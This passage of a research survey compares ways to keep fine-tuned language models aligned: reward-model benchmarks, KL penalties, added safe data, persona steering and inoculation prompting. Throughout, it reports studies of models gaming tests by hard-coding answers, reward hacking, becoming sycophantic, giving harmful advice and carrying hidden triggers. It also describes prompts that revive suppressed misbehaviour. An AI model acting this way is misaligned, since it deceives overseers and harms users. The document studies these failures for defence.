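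Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the rankings unchanged, but it changes the best policy as much as making the KL penalty 100 times stronger would. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites a finding that training depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across a policy's answers, as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* tested its scores against results for 113 reward models and found that the scores predict best-of-N performance well. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. A shared family can't be decisive, though, since the Llama-based V2 model trained a better Qwen policy than the smaller Qwen-based one.

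*R-Align* (2026) found that when reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, their accuracy on the final choice only weakly predicts policy quality. A score that also checks whether the reasons are sound correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, will fail when the policy starts to write long, bad answers.

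Benchmark scores predict policy quality less reliably when reward models are judged on individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the policies trained with them using PPO. The rank correlation between the two was 0.37 for its own benchmark and at most 0.14 for two older ones. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. If so, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

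The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also matter more than a few points of reward-model accuracy. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model, which scores 94.1% on RewardBench, to train Llama 3.1 70B with two algorithms. Llama's score on ArenaHard rose from 55.7% to 58.6% with PPO and to 85.0% with REINFORCE, a simpler method that compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt. A developer who had tried only PPO might have concluded that the reward model was barely useful.

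## Does added safe data protect a model during fine-tuning better than a penalty?

Developers who train reward models choose their own data, but a company that sells fine-tuning has less control because its customers upload the examples. Customers expect the model to learn from those examples, and the company still has to keep it safe on everything else. Screening the uploads helps only partly, since a small, narrow dataset can change how a model behaves on unrelated topics.

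Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment that revealed it. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. Even training on unpopular tastes in art can have this effect, so a provider can't rely on spotting the dangerous datasets.

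Kaczér and colleagues compared penalties and added data on this problem. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples in each dataset. A judge model scored answers to general questions for alignment and coherence. The team also tested whether the models had learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Learning it counts as a success in this experiment, even though the behaviour is harmful, because a safeguard that blocks it might also stop a customer from teaching the model something unusual but legitimate.

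### The restraints

The team computed the KL penalty, with coefficient $\lambda$, on the fine-tuning examples. LDIFS, a feature-distance penalty, uses the model's internal activations instead of its output, penalizing the squared distance between them and the original model's activations at every fifth layer.

Persona-vector steering changes the computation during training. The team ran the original model with an "evil" system prompt and with a helpful one, and subtracted the average activations to get a direction $e$. During fine-tuning they added this direction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

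$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

The added vector pushes the model towards bad behaviour during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training, which also removes the push.

On the data side, the simplest method mixes in random examples from WildGuardMix, a general instruction dataset, using only its harmless requests. A second version keeps the prompts but has the original model write the answers. The third selects examples by comparing their loss under the aligned model, $L_{\mathrm{al}}$, with their average loss under models that the team had deliberately misaligned on other datasets, $\bar L_{\mathrm{mis}}$:

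$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\mathrm{mis}} - L_{\mathrm{al}}}{L_{\mathrm{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

An answer scores high when an aligned model is likely to give it and a misaligned model is not. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps very predictable answers from dominating. An answer with a loss of 0.03 under the misaligned model and 0.01 under the aligned model would score 2 without $\varepsilon$, but only 0.18 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

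Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so the team dropped any answer with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near its start.

### Similar protection, different side effects

The table gives percentages for the 7B model, with 5% extra examples for each data method. The first four columns show how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions, so lower is better. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets.

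| Restraint | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent general answers | Narrow bad behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Random safe data | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
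| Original model's answers | 0.79 | 2.54 | 4.50 | 1.63 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Selected safe data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect. Averaged over the datasets, misaligned answers fell by 91.5% with the KL penalty, 94.3% with selected data and 96.6% with the persona vector. These differences are small for results from single runs. The same KL setting on legal advice gave 2.21% in one result and 2.96% in another, and on medical advice the KL penalty and selected data differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The persona vector did better than selected data on code and medical advice, and worse on the other two datasets.

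The stronger evidence for selected data is that it preserved the narrow behaviour, while the KL penalty nearly halved it. With the persona vector, the model gave harmful answers to 3.9% of legal questions, compared with 22.7% after unrestrained training.

Selecting the safe data matters mostly for coherence. Raising the share of random safe data from 5% to 20% increased incoherent answers to 29.6%, well above the level without any protection. With selected data, they stayed at 12.8%. Steering and penalties on the model's outputs both produced even fewer incoherent answers, so a provider that cares most about coherence might not choose to add safe data.

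Adding safe data worked less well on the 32B model. With 5% selected data, 7.9% of general answers were misaligned after medical training, against 2.5% with the KL penalty. The KL penalty also did better on code and security advice, and random data beat selected data on legal and security advice. The larger model needed more safe examples, and with 20% selected data, misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.3% on all four datasets. The KL penalty again suppressed much of the narrow behaviour, and the persona vector almost eliminated it except on code.

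At the 5% level, selected data adds about 270 examples to each run, which takes little extra compute. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs, and a provider only has to score them once.

### Can customers still teach the model something new?

To test this without harmful data, the team created arithmetic tasks in which the usual symbols have new meanings. If + means multiplication, then 4 + 2 equals 8. They also used questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in post-training data. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, with the range across three sets of redefined symbols.

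| Training | Ordinary arithmetic | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.8 | 0.0–1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0–37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0–1.0 | 44.6 |
| Persona vector | 36.8 | 31.8–39.2 | 48.8 |
| Selected safe data | 37.1 | 32.5–38.5 | 40.3 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new symbols. But the same penalty did not hurt results on Faroese, which is much closer to what a customer might want. Persona vectors improved the Faroese score by 7 to 8 points. The gain was consistent over five runs, but nobody has a good explanation for it.

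Steering failed in a small reinforcement learning test. The team trained a 3B model on school maths with GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training, and to 88% with a KL penalty. Steering with the persona vector, at the strength used in the other tests, reduced accuracy to 38%. The vector probably spoils the answers that the model samples during training. Adding 5% random safe data left accuracy at 91%. This test measured only maths, so it doesn't show which method prevents misalignment under reinforcement learning.

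### It matters which prompts the restraint covers

Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty also applies to the answers that the customer wants the model to learn. The SFT loss falls as the model learns to answer "8" to the redefined sum, but the penalty rises as the model moves away from its original answer, "6".

A one-token calculation shows how strong this conflict can be. Suppose that the original model gives the new answer a probability $p_0$ of one in a million, and that fine-tuning raises it to $p$. The loss is

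$$-\log p + \lambda\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strength Kaczér and colleagues used, the loss is lowest at a probability of about 68%, so an answer that needs five such tokens would be right only 15% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at 9%. The measured scores were lower than 15%, so this conflict may not be the whole explanation. The team reports only one penalty strength on these tasks, and a weaker penalty might have let the model learn.

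Faroese may have been unaffected by the problem because the answers are phrases taken from a passage in the prompt. The original model would assign such phrases a much higher probability than a wrong sum.

Safe examples train the model to answer other prompts, such as a question about cooking, as an aligned model would. They don't directly penalize learning a new meaning for +. The two goals compete only because they depend on the same weights.

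The results at different penalty strengths fit this account, with one exception. On legal advice, raising $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 0.1 cut general misalignment from 18.4% to 3.0%, but also cut the narrow behaviour from 19.6% to 9.2%. Much of the protection seems to come from the model learning less of the dataset. On code, however, $\lambda = 0.03$ cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. A provider doesn't know in advance which kind of dataset a customer will upload.

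If the prompts are what matters, a KL penalty on other prompts should do much better. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Selective Generalization*, using Qwen3 8B and harmful medical advice. They had about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, close to the number of safe examples that Kaczér and colleagues added at the 5% level. They either mixed these into the training data or used them only to compute a KL penalty.

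The penalty worked better than adding safe data. Mixing in safe examples did not prevent broad misalignment unless they were weighted heavily enough to hurt learning of the medical task. The penalty also gave a better trade-off than more elaborate methods, including one that constrained internal activations on the same examples and one that removed any part of a training step that conflicted with them.

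This result reverses Kaczér and colleagues' ranking of data and penalty, and the comparison is fairer than theirs because both methods used the same safe examples. As in the replay experiments, the penalty gives the model more information from each example and pulls it towards the original model rather than towards whoever wrote the answers. With SFT, the model can also memorise a few hundred recorded answers.

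This doesn't show that penalties are better in general. Azarbal and colleagues didn't select their examples by the loss gap, and a more diverse safety dataset worked better than the one in their main comparison. In a second experiment, where a small model became sycophantic after maths training, the results varied too much between runs to rank the methods firmly. Neither team used the selected examples both as training data and as the text for a penalty. That comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from the selection.

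### How long does the protection last?

Kaczér and colleagues also report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the protection a KL penalty gives is fragile. After a little further training without the penalty, the misalignment spreads beyond the narrow domain. Soligo and colleagues argue that being bad in general is an easier solution for the model than being bad in one domain, because it requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. The penalty keeps the model at the harder solution, and once it is removed, training moves the model towards the easier one.

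The fragility matters most when customers can download the weights and train without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on safe data, so its protection may be just as fragile.

A more targeted penalty has the same weakness. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of separate features. They looked for features that changed when Llama 3.1 8B became misaligned on financial advice. They kept 20 that passed a causal test, in which strengthening the change made the original model misaligned and reversing it repaired the misaligned one. Fine-tuning then used the loss

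$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, $z_k^0$ is its activity in the original model, and $K^+$ and $K^-$ contain the features that rise and fall with misalignment. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the bad direction.

Across six domains, this method cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%. LDIFS, which restrained activations indiscriminately, did not reduce misalignment, so the success of an internal penalty seems to depend on choosing the right features. The method also offered a better trade-off than an ordinary KL penalty, persona-vector steering and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't compare it with added safe data.

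After several passes through the data, the misalignment came back even under a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers above the penalised one did not prevent this, and a new search in the penalised layer found other features that could produce the behaviour. The misalignment had apparently returned through features other than the 20 that the penalty covered.

Stopping training early might avoid emergent misalignment without a penalty or extra data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) checked models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code. On average, they had acquired 93% of the skill before emergent misalignment appeared, though in one run the figure was only 75%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, tried 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset and found none that improved broad alignment while reaching a similar or lower training loss. The two findings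 are compatible if the last few per cent of learning causes most of the misalignment, but then a customer who wants the model to learn the dataset fully still needs some other protection.

### Safe data can hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the usual questions. This agrees with Kaczér and colleagues' finding that a small share of safe data gives substantial protection. The strongest evidence against relying on added data, however, comes from tests with different questions.

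The team then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. Misaligned answers rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. When the insecure share was cut to 20%, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%. The models had learned to behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. The bad behaviour included the same broad range of harmful answers as before, not just bad code.

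Kaczér and colleagues asked each general question in three formats but report a combined score, so a failure specific to one format could be averaged out. Their ranking may also change if models are tested in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data. A penalty computed on that data restrains the model in those contexts, which is where Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden misalignment, while general safe data restrains it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test KL penalties or persona vectors, so it is still unknown whether restraining the model in those contexts helps.

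Adding safe data can make an unwanted behaviour more likely, depending on which data is chosen. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, always for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Adding general instruction data instead had no such effect.

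Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. If every number list comes with both the name and the hidden trait, the model can link the trait to the task instead of the name. Adding clean lists without the name breaks the link to the task, so the model links the trait to the name. They found a similar but weaker effect with misalignment. Training only on examples of cheating on a grading test, all under one unusual system prompt, led to 6.7% misaligned answers under that prompt. Adding clean answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt raised this to 15.7%, compared with 9.7% when the added data was general instructions and 6.0% when it was maths problems.

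Azarbal and colleagues found that narrow safety data protects mainly against failures on related topics. Safe examples that resemble the customer's data may therefore give a provider the best protection where it is most needed, but they may also be the most likely to teach the model a trigger. General data, such as the WildGuardMix examples, carries less of that risk. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and other signs of where a dataset came from before mixing, but haven't tested this.

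Safe data can also consist of a model's statements about itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, and mixed in such statements. This reduced misalignment more than ordinary harmless data or inoculation prompting did, but the comparison covers only one dataset, and the largest mixture added 50% more examples.

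The timing of safe data also matters. When Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B on correct financial or medical advice and then on risky financial advice, it became more misaligned than a model trained only on the risky advice. The same correct advice brought misalignment almost back to its original level when it was used after the harmful training. A provider using such data should therefore add it during or after the customer's training, then test the model on prompts that look like the customer's own.

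## Can bad examples be made harmless by relabelling the prompts?

Adding safe data leaves the harmful examples unchanged. A developer can instead keep the harmful answers and rewrite each prompt to ask for the bad behaviour its answer shows. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this method independently, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

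Suppose each problem in a programming dataset comes with one visible test, and every recorded solution cheats. For example, one task is to write a function that squares a number, the test checks it on 3, and the recorded solution returns 9. Ordinary SFT on this data teaches a model to hard-code answers. Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and leaves the answers and the SFT loss unchanged. After training, the developer drops the sentence and uses the model with normal prompts.

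Wichers and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen 2 7B and counted a solution as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. Every solution in the training data was hard-coded, but with two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model still wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. It probably learned from the cheating examples how to write valid Python and respond to a request for code, since they still demonstrate both.

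### Why asking for cheating can prevent it

Wichers and colleagues suggest that the added sentence removes the pressure to learn the behaviour. If a model already hard-codes when told to, it gives the training answers a high probability, so training changes it little. Without the sentence, the same answers have a low probability, and training raises it by changing how the model responds to ordinary requests.

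They also give a rough formula for how much a behaviour increases under normal prompts:

$$\Delta T = k\,\big(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}}\big)$$

Here $T_{\text{data}}$ is how often the training answers show the behaviour, $T_{\text{asked}}$ is how often the original model shows it when the prompt asks for it, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to normal prompts. Suppose all the training answers show cheating and $k$ is 0.8. If the original model cheats 90% of the time when asked, cheating on normal prompts rises by 8 percentage points. If it cheats only 5% of the time when asked, the rise is 76 points.

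The formula also predicts that if a prompt brings out a wanted trait along with the unwanted one, it removes the pressure to learn either. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for brevity during training kept the model from learning to be brief but let it learn to be playful. Asking for playfulness kept it from learning to be playful or empathetic, probably because playful answers tend to be warm.

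Across four settings, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Qwen 2 7B, the model in the coding example, is an exception. Some prompts worked on it even though none had made it hard-code before training, so low surprise at the start can't be the whole explanation.

Tan and colleagues showed that the effect of a prompt during fine-tuning depends on what the model has already learned about it. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B that a persona called Alice answers in German and one called Bob in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." Bob still answered in Spanish. When they did not first teach the model about the two personas, the same fine-tuning made Bob answer in German.

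Teaching a model to behave differently under different labels is an older idea than inoculation. Korbak and colleagues (2023) used control tokens to mark pretraining documents as good or bad, so that a developer could later ask for good text. As Wichers and colleagues point out, such methods require each example to be judged. With inoculation, the developer only has to describe the bad behaviour and can add that description to every prompt.

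Recontextualization, a similar method from late 2025, applies the idea to answers that a model writes itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes it as having the model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training the model on those answers under a prompt that permits it. This makes $T_{\text{data}}$ lower than $T_{\text{asked}}$ in the formula above, so the misbehaviour should become rarer than before training.

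### What the two founding papers found

Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with a method that leaves training unchanged and adds a safety instruction at test time. All the inoculation prompts did better than that method on the coding task. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one forbidding C#, did much worse than the inoculation prompts.

In a second task, Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive. Telling the model about this pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy lost because of it. Inoculation also made Gemma 2B less likely to agree with wrong answers to maths problems, and made a model trained on Reddit arguments less abusive. On clean data, the added prompts did not significantly harm task performance, but they weakened general instruction following in one of two tests.

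Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, often still in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on evaluation criteria and unpopular tastes in art. This sharply reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

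A later paper, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, reports that inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each.

### Other prompts can bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model has still been trained on the bad answers, and some prompts can make it behave badly. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" made a model inoculated against insecure code give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

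Dubiński and colleagues found more such prompts. One of their datasets contains 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name, provided the question used the dataset's answer format. They inoculated the model with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this largely removed the behaviour when there was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 90% in others.

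Similar wording is only a rough guide to which prompts will revive a behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity between internal states predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did, though only in Qwen 2.5 models and for two behaviours.

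Choosing an inoculation prompt is also difficult because small differences in wording can greatly change how well it works. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Tan and colleagues found that "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

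The sycophancy result may be weaker than it looked, because a model can stop telling users they're right without learning to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

### How much would any fixed prompt do?

Inoculated models are trained with one prompt and tested with another. That change alone could suppress a behaviour, because a model can link whatever it learns to a phrase that appears in every training example. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* with irrelevant prompts, including the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise.

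In some of Riché and Warncke's experiments, irrelevant prompts suppressed traits partly or completely. One such prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait as well, as one would expect if the model links everything it learns to the prompt. When they used thousands of rephrasings instead of one fixed sentence, the wanted trait usually returned, but in most setups much of the unwanted one did too. On insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection entirely.

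These results come from one run per condition. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress anything in the Spanish and capitals experiment, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models improved more with inoculation than with placebo prompts. So the meaning of the prompt has some effect, but Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the improvement it explains, and the proportion seems to vary between setups. A fair test of inoculation needs an irrelevant prompt of similar length as a control.

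### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt has already made those answers likely. This may be why, as Mallen observes, general prompts work well there while SFT needs specific ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this setting by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. When they restored that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Related prompts no longer had any effect. In Qwen3 32B, however, using the model's own answers did not help substantially.

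In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation substantially reduced the emergent misalignment that followed. Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's risk reports, write that the company has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

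Preventing the hacking itself is harder. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues (2026) in which inoculation gave only partial protection. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found hacking rates between 23% and 45% under four test prompts after inoculated training on coding tasks, compared with 50% for an unprotected model under its training prompt. The paper's own method, a regulariser, suppressed hacking under all four prompts and kept the accuracy gain, so changing the objective worked better here than changing the prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a better result for inoculation on a simple arithmetic puzzle, where two Qwen models hacked almost every time with the added sentence and almost never without it.

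### Repairs from 2026

Standard inoculation never shows the model good behaviour under a normal prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes stratified inoculation, which adds examples of this. It needs a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data in the main experiments. These appear under many ordinary prompts, often enough to make up a quarter of the training run, and all the other examples get the inoculation prompt. In six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait.

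Users can still trigger the bad trait by typing the inoculation prompt, though. Africa and Holmes replace the prompt with a new token that they add to the model's vocabulary. Before using it for inoculation, they train only that token's vectors, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They delete the token before release so that users can't type it.

They tested this on the hard-coding problem with newer models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows percentages. "When asked" covers the English inoculation prompt and four variations on it.

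| Model and method | Hard-codes unasked | Hard-codes when asked | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, stratified | 4.9 | 75.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, invented word | 4.4 | 29.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma, stratified | 5.3 | 80.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemma, invented word | 5.4 | 73.7 | 62.8 |
| OLMo, stratified | 5.7 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| OLMo, invented word | 5.6 | 10.4 | 55.6 |

Without inoculation, the three models hard-coded 87% to 99% of the time when not asked to. Both methods nearly eliminated this, although the clean examples in their training data account for some of the reduction. The invented word mainly changes how the models respond when a user asks them to cheat. It helped little on Gemma, which hard-coded 97% of the time when asked even before training.

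The new token needs training before it can serve as a label. When Africa and Holmes used a copy of the vectors for "thing", typing "thing" often brought the trait back. When they used a random vector, typing the letter "z" brought it back on Qwen. The trained token also failed on sycophancy and harassment, and an attacker with the model's weights could partly recover harmful behaviour in two of the three models.

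In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training prompt with a description of the flawed evaluator, then name a better one at test time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. The model's answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. In a second test, they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with users' sums. Correct labels cut false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but the model learned to use them in only six of the nine runs.

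### When relabelling beats deletion

The original Llama model, which was not trained on the slanted answers, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through training on the biased data. When bad examples teach nothing useful, deleting them is better than relabelling them, and it also leaves no behaviour for a later prompt to bring back.

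Relabelling is most useful when the same answer contains something worth learning and something harmful. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared it with filtering on data where 95% of the examples showed both traits. Models trained on only the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait than models trained with stratified inoculation. Repeating the clean examples to fill a full-length run helped, but in some setups many of the resulting answers were too poor to score. The main comparison fixes the clean share at 5%, so it doesn't show how large that share must be for filtering to match stratified inoculation.

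Replacing the bad answers with clean ones works even better, if a developer has the resources to do it. Models trained entirely on clean answers to the same requests kept slightly more of the wanted trait than the inoculated models and showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts.

Stratified inoculation also needs a filter to find its clean set. Marking a mixed example as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, but inoculating a clean example by mistake had little effect. The filter can therefore be strict, because a developer can inoculate every doubtful example and still train the model on it. Strict filtering without inoculation would discard those examples.

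Relabelling can also help when nobody can find the bad examples. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 samples of secure code and 6,000 of insecure code, with a secret trigger in the prompts of the insecure ones. In a prompt added to all the data, they told the model that the assistant is evil only when an unusual token appears. This greatly weakened the trigger, and they didn't have to identify it or the poisoned samples. The developer still has to suspect that a trigger exists, because an inoculation prompt that doesn't mention one has little effect.

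## Does the data-first view hold in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between data and objective, because the current policy determines which training answers exist and the reward determines how much each one counts. If a model writes answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, a basic reinforcement learning update follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

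This is the SFT update with a weight $A_i$ on each answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples many answers, keeps those that pass a check and runs SFT on them, so its weights are 1 and 0. GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

### Four answers to one problem

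Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If one answer is right, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. GRPO then gives the right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.58. Plain REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the weight, without comparing the answers.

| Right answers out of four | GRPO: right / wrong | Plain REINFORCE: right / wrong | RFT: right / wrong |
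|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −1 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 1 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 0 / – | 1 / – | 1 / – |

When all four sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, plain REINFORCE makes each of them less likely, although none of them shows what the model should write instead. If the model can never solve the problem, these updates average out to zero over many samples, so any one batch adds only noise. GRPO does not update on a prompt when the sampled answers are all wrong or all right.

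Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this built-in filter explains GRPO's success. They took prompts from a pool of about 860,000 maths problems and sampled four answers to each. Their method, Reinforce-Rej, is plain REINFORCE, except that it drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. In these runs, RFT drew new answers from the current model at every iteration. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three maths benchmarks.

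| Method | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RFT with clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Reinforce-Rej matches GRPO on both models. In further runs on Llama, dropping only the prompts whose answers were all wrong brought most of the gain, while dropping only those whose answers were all right did little. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that sample selection matters more than algorithm design.

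The objective matters more than that in the paper's own table. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by about 20% since the model wrote the answer. Adding it to RFT raised scores by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama without changing RFT's rule for choosing answers. Adding the prompt filter to REINFORCE raised scores by 2.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. The two changes helped by similar amounts overall, though clipping helped more on Qwen and the filter helped more on Llama.

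Another result fits the filtering account poorly. Subtracting the group's mean reward in REINFORCE gives every answer in an all-right or all-wrong group a weight of zero, so it also filters out those groups. But this version earned no more reward than plain REINFORCE, and it moved the model further from its starting point. Xiong and colleagues see this as possible instability. The result may mean that filtering helps only when the remaining answers have suitable weights, and those weights are part of the objective.

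Wrong answers were also useful. RFT with clipping learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first hundred iterations, then slowed as the model's outputs became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept Llama's outputs more varied and improved the later stages of RFT.

### Giving a simpler method the same prompts

Reinforce-Rej selects its prompts again at every step. If selection is what matters, a developer might hope to select the informative prompts once and use them with a simpler method. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this on an artificial counting task where a program can check every answer exactly. A problem might ask the model to triple each multiple of 7 from 7 to 32 and add the results, which gives 210.

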